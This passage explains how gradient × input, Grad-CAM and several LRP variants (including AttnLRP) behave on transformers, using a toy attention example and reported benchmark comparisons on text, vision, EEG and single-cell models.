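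The finding on trust and satisfaction is weak evidence that the methods are equal. Kares and colleagues had calculated that they needed 174 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium difference, so the study could easily have missed a small one. Grad-CAM's advantage is more informative because the researchers had predicted that guided backpropagation would do better. Guided backpropagation may have done worse because its maps hardly change with the class, which makes them less useful for judging whether the predicted class is right.

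The study did not include plain gradient maps or LRP, and it measured usefulness for one task. A coarse map can help someone predict a classifier's mistakes even if it gets the details wrong, and an accurate map can be too noisy to use. A map with good mathematical scores therefore still needs to be tested with the people who will rely on it.

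## Applying the three methods to transformers

Most results so far come from convolutional networks, whose filters keep the same weights for every image. A transformer also has attention weights that it computes from the input, and this changes what a backward pass measures.

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and usually square patches in an image. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes all the tokens through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small fully connected network, which processes each token separately. Both have skip connections.

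The attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of every token, which gives one attention logit per token. Softmax turns these logits into weights p that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted sum of the values:

output = Σ_i p_i × v_i

Layer normalisation subtracts a token's mean from each of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation.

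### Explaining the choice of the next token

A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and at the end of a text it gives each token a logit for coming next. A map can explain one token's logit or the difference between that logit and another token's. The difference is usually the better target, because part of a logit may be common to all the tokens and have no effect on the prediction. Studies of other transformers use the same kind of target. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, explained the difference between the positive and negative outputs of a sentiment classifier. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, explained the difference between the logits of two closely related types of blood cell.

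If an answer has several tokens, each token needs its own map, because the network computes each later token's logit from text that includes the earlier ones. If two possible answers begin with the same token, the user should compare them at the first token where they differ.

The backward pass ends at the token embeddings. Summing the signed attributions across each embedding gives one value per token, and summing these values over a word's tokens gives one value per word, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did for gene names. The gradient alone is harder to interpret for text than for pixels because a slightly altered embedding does not correspond to a word.

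A toy model with one attention layer receives the input "She left Italy for France and landed in", and the target is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Only "France" and "Italy" affect this target through their values. The query comes from the last word, "in", and equals 1.

| | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 1.10 | 0 |
| Attention logit | 1.10 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.75 | 0.25 |
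| Value | 4 | −4 |

The lead of "Paris" is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

### How attention and normalisation distort the gradient

Gradient × input assigns 3 to the value of "France" and −1 to the value of "Italy", which already add up to the lead of 2. But the gradient also passes through the attention weights. Raising the attention logit of "France" moves weight from "Italy" to "France", so the derivative of the lead with respect to that logit is 0.75 × 0.25 × 8 = 1.5. Multiplied by the logit of 1.10, this gives 1.65, which gradient × input assigns to both the key of "France" and the query of "in". The total is therefore 5.30 instead of 2. Ali and colleagues prove, under a simplifying assumption, that the excess is twice the covariance between the attention logits and the values, which is 2 × 1.65 here.

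A saturated softmax causes the opposite error. If the query rises to 10, "France" gets almost all the attention and the lead is about 4. The derivative with respect to the attention logit for "France" falls to 0.00014, and gradient × input assigns "in" only 0.0015, even though setting the query to zero would divide the attention equally and reduce the lead to 0.

Doubling every number in a token also doubles their standard deviation, so layer normalisation gives almost the same output. The sum of gradient × input over the token measures the effect of this kind of proportional change, so it is close to zero. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of the relevance that remains after this step is ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With an ε of 0.00001 and a variance of 1, that is about 0.001%.

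The individual values usually aren't zero, but the positive and negative ones cancel. In the extreme case of a token with only two numbers, 3 and 1 become 1 and −1 after normalisation, and so do 4 and 1, so both derivatives are zero. Yet changing the 3 to 0 would reverse the signs of both outputs.

Ali and colleagues compared the totals of gradient × input maps with the outputs of a transformer trained on handwritten digits and found that the two were almost anticorrelated. A transformer's gradient still correctly measures sensitivity to small changes, but users should not read gradient × input as shares of the score.

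### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches, arranged in 14 rows and 14 columns. It adds a class token, which represents no part of the image and which the classifier uses to make its prediction. Each of the 197 tokens has 768 numbers. Grad-CAM needs two extra steps before it can compute a map:

1. Remove the class token and its derivatives.
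2. Put the other 196 tokens back in their rows and columns. The first number of every token now forms one 14-by-14 feature map, the second number forms another, and so on up to 768.

The averaging, weighting and final ReLU then work as they do for a convolutional network.

Grad-CAM gives a blank map at the output of the last block if the classifier uses only the class token. No later step moves information from the patch tokens to the class token, so changing a patch token there cannot change the score. All 196 patch derivatives are therefore zero, and min–max scaling divides zero by zero. Using the tokens from before the last attention layer, such as the input to the last block, avoids this. Some transformers average the patch tokens instead of using a class token. If a single linear layer follows the average, Grad-CAM on those patch tokens equals CAM.

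Averaging the derivatives causes a problem with class tokens. Suppose two patches have an activation of 1 in the same channel, and the last attention layer gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the channel feeds directly into the score and the attention weights stay fixed, the derivatives are also 0.9 and 0.1. Grad-CAM replaces both with 0.5, so the patches look equally important even though the class token drew mostly on the first. HiResCAM's formula keeps the two derivatives separate and gives 0.9 and 0.1.

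Token activations, unlike ordinary feature maps, can also be negative. A negative activation multiplied by a negative weight counts as support for the class, so a channel's map no longer simply shows where a feature is present. Every attention layer can move information between distant patches, so a bright cell may reflect pixels anywhere in the image.

### LRP with constant attention weights

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure how much each attention head (one of several parallel attention computations in a layer) contributed to a transformer's output, and stopped the backward pass at the heads. Ali and colleagues continued the pass to the input and changed the two steps that had distorted the gradient.

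They treat the attention weights as constants, which makes the attention layer an ordinary linear layer. The basic LRP rule then divides the relevance of an output token j among the tokens that fed it:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i × p_ij / Σ_h (x_h × p_hj)] × R_j

They also treat the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant, but still subtract the mean. For the two-number token, the first output of 1 then splits into 1.5 and −0.5. Both rules conserve relevance, except for the share absorbed by biases and any stabilising constant.

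Neither rule requires special LRP software. In PyTorch, the user calls `detach()` on the attention weights and on the standard deviation, which stops derivatives from passing through them, and then computes gradient × input as usual. In tests by Ali and colleagues, the resulting scores summed to values much closer to the network's outputs than ordinary gradient × input scores did.

LRP also needs a rule for the activation functions in the fully connected parts. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) passes their relevance back unchanged, and notes that early transformer versions of LRP left these parts out. This identity rule is equivalent to replacing the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) likewise computes LRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in a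 single backward pass.

Treating attention weights as constants leaves out how tokens influence those weights. In the toy sentence, "France" gets a score of 3, "Italy" gets −1 and "in" gets 0, although the query from "in" directs the attention towards "France".

### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, propagate relevance through the attention weights as well. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out the rules:

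- **Products.** Each product of an attention weight and a value sends half its relevance to the weight and half to the value. The same rule later divides the relevance of an attention logit between the query and the key.
- **Softmax.** The attention logit z_i receives R(z_i) = z_i × [R(p_i) − p_i × Σ_h R(p_h)], where R(p_i) is the relevance of its attention weight.

In the toy sentence, the product for "France" has a relevance of 3, which is split equally between its weight and value, 1.5 each. The weight and value of "Italy" get −0.5 each. The relevances of the two weights sum to 1, so the softmax rule gives the attention logit of "France" a relevance of 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) = 0.82. This is split equally between "France" and "in".

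| Method | France | Italy | in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 4.65 | −1 | 1.65 | 5.30 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.91 | −0.5 | 0.41 | 1.82 |
| Drop in the lead when all the word's numbers are set to 0 | 4 | −1 | 2 | – |

AttnLRP assigns some relevance to "in", but its total falls short of 2. The AttnLRP paper describes its rules as conserving relevance locally, which is true of the product rule but generally not of the softmax rule as printed. For example, if all the attention logits are zero, the softmax rule returns zero relevance, and half the layer's relevance is lost.

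AttnLRP does not solve the saturation problem in attention. Its softmax rule uses the softmax derivative, so saturation affects it in nearly the same way as it affects gradients. With a query of 10, AttnLRP assigns 2 of the lead of 4 to the values and only 0.0007 to the query and key together.

The scores that the product rule assigns also depend on the order in which a network multiplies. You et al. give the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three numbers. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the rule assigns 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero would make the product zero. The team also found that two equivalent orders of multiplication gave different scores in small networks that used attention without softmax.

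One experiment compared relevance scores from two versions of LRP with the effect of removing one word at a time from film reviews classified by BERT. The version that treats attention weights as constants matched these effects better, especially in the middle and late layers, although the AttnLRP product rule could help in earlier layers. AttnLRP did better on insertion and deletion tests, which change many words together. The two results are compatible because removing single words misses evidence that other words can replace.

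### A class-specific map from attention weights

Attention weights by themselves are a poor explanation of a class score. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all the blocks, gives the same map for every class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf published a class-specific alternative in 2021:

1. For every attention weight, compute its LRP relevance and the derivative of the class score with respect to it.
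2. Multiply the two, set negative products to zero and average over the attention heads.
3. Add 1 to each token's link with itself, to represent the skip connection.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices of all the blocks, and arrange the class token's values for the patches in a grid.

A later version by the same team replaces the LRP relevance in step 2 with the attention weight. For the toy sentence, the weights multiplied by their derivatives are 3 and −1, so step 2 gives 3 for "France" and 0 for "Italy". If the target is instead the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", step 2 gives 0 and 1. The map changes with the target, but it omits evidence against the target and its values don't add up to the score. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) uses the same kind of rollout but keeps only the relevance from attention heads it identifies as important.

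### Comparative results

Ali and colleagues tested their own rules by replacing every word in a text with a placeholder, then restoring the words ranked highest in each map. The table shows the average probability of the correct class for two sets of film reviews, where higher values are better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 |
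| Later method by Chefer and colleagues | 0.821 | 0.872 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| LRP, constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| LRP, constant normalisation only | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| LRP, both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the normalisation rule. Holding only the attention weights constant made little difference on SST-2 and slightly worsened the result on IMDB. Wolf co-authored both the new rules and the method by Chefer and colleagues, so the comparison is not between two fully independent teams.

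Achtibat and colleagues also report that their own method, AttnLRP, was more faithful than other methods on language models such as LLaMa 2 and on vision transformers. Lee and Millan Arias compared DynamicLRP with AttnLRP on ViT-B/16. They replaced patches with blurred copies, once from the most relevant to the least and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two score curves. Both versions of LRP scored 1.46, integrated gradients 0.10, gradient × input −0.003 and a random order −0.023.

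The DynamicLRP version skipped the softmax, so its score is not evidence for AttnLRP's softmax rule. The test also ranked each patch by its highest pixel value, which probably penalises noisy maps such as gradient × input more than summing the patch's pixel values would.

Lee and Millan Arias then tested two language models that find the answer to a question in a passage. The map's highest-ranked token lay within the model's own answer in 97.47% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.64% for Flan-T5-large. The more widely quoted figures of 93.70% and 95.06% are based on the correct answers instead, so they partly measure the models' accuracy. The test did not include gradient maps. It may also be easy to pass, because RoBERTa scores each token as a possible start or end of the answer at that token's own position.

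In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), who were not on the teams that developed these rules, applied AttnLRP to LaBraM. LaBraM is a transformer trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers first trained it to detect heartbeats, whose electrical signal is strongest at the electrode nearest the heart. In every training run, AttnLRP correctly concentrated the relevance at that electrode.

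They then trained the network to tell whether people were moving, or imagining moving, their left or right hand. To test the maps, they replaced up to ten of the 64 channels with average values and measured how far the score moved towards the opposite decision. The average change was 0.804 with LRP, 0.340 with gradient × input and 0.052 with a random order. The 596 recordings came from only about 11 people, and the test covered one trained model, the best of five. The LRP maps also used the γ-rule in the model's early convolutional layers, so the gain may not come entirely from the attention rules.

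The maps helped expose a possible shortcut. Unsuccessful models relied on electrodes near the eyes, and even the successful ones seemed to use signals related to eye movements. When the team removed the suspect electrodes and trained 20 new models, the median accuracy fell from 73.6% to 53.0%, close to chance. However, the averaged maps sometimes changed sign between training runs, so the team interpreted only the size of the relevance.

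Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a removal test to choose the LRP rules for three transformers that identify cell types from gene activity. The score is again the difference between the results of removing the least relevant inputs first and removing the most relevant inputs first. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between models.

| Model | Random order | Attention rollout | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP | LRP, constant attention weights |
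|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.013 | 0.017 | −0.600 | 1.160 | 1.283 | 1.198 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.005 | −0.002 | −0.121 | 0.068 | 0.945 | 1.085 |
| scGPT | −0.008 | 0.885 | 0.268 | −1.576 | 5.140 | 4.948 |

AttnLRP did better on two models, and treating attention weights as constant did better on the third, but the differences are only 4 to 15%. Gradient × input did worse than a random order on the two models adapted from language models. Its negative scores mean that removing the inputs it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest. Integrated gradients nearly matched LRP on one model but did very poorly on another. Rezaei Jafari also co-developed some of the LRP rules in the study, and the team chose the rules using the same test that produced these scores.

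None of these comparisons from 2025 and 2026 includes Grad-CAM. A transformer version of LRP did better than Grad-CAM in the earlier cartoon-bird benchmark by Hesse and colleagues.
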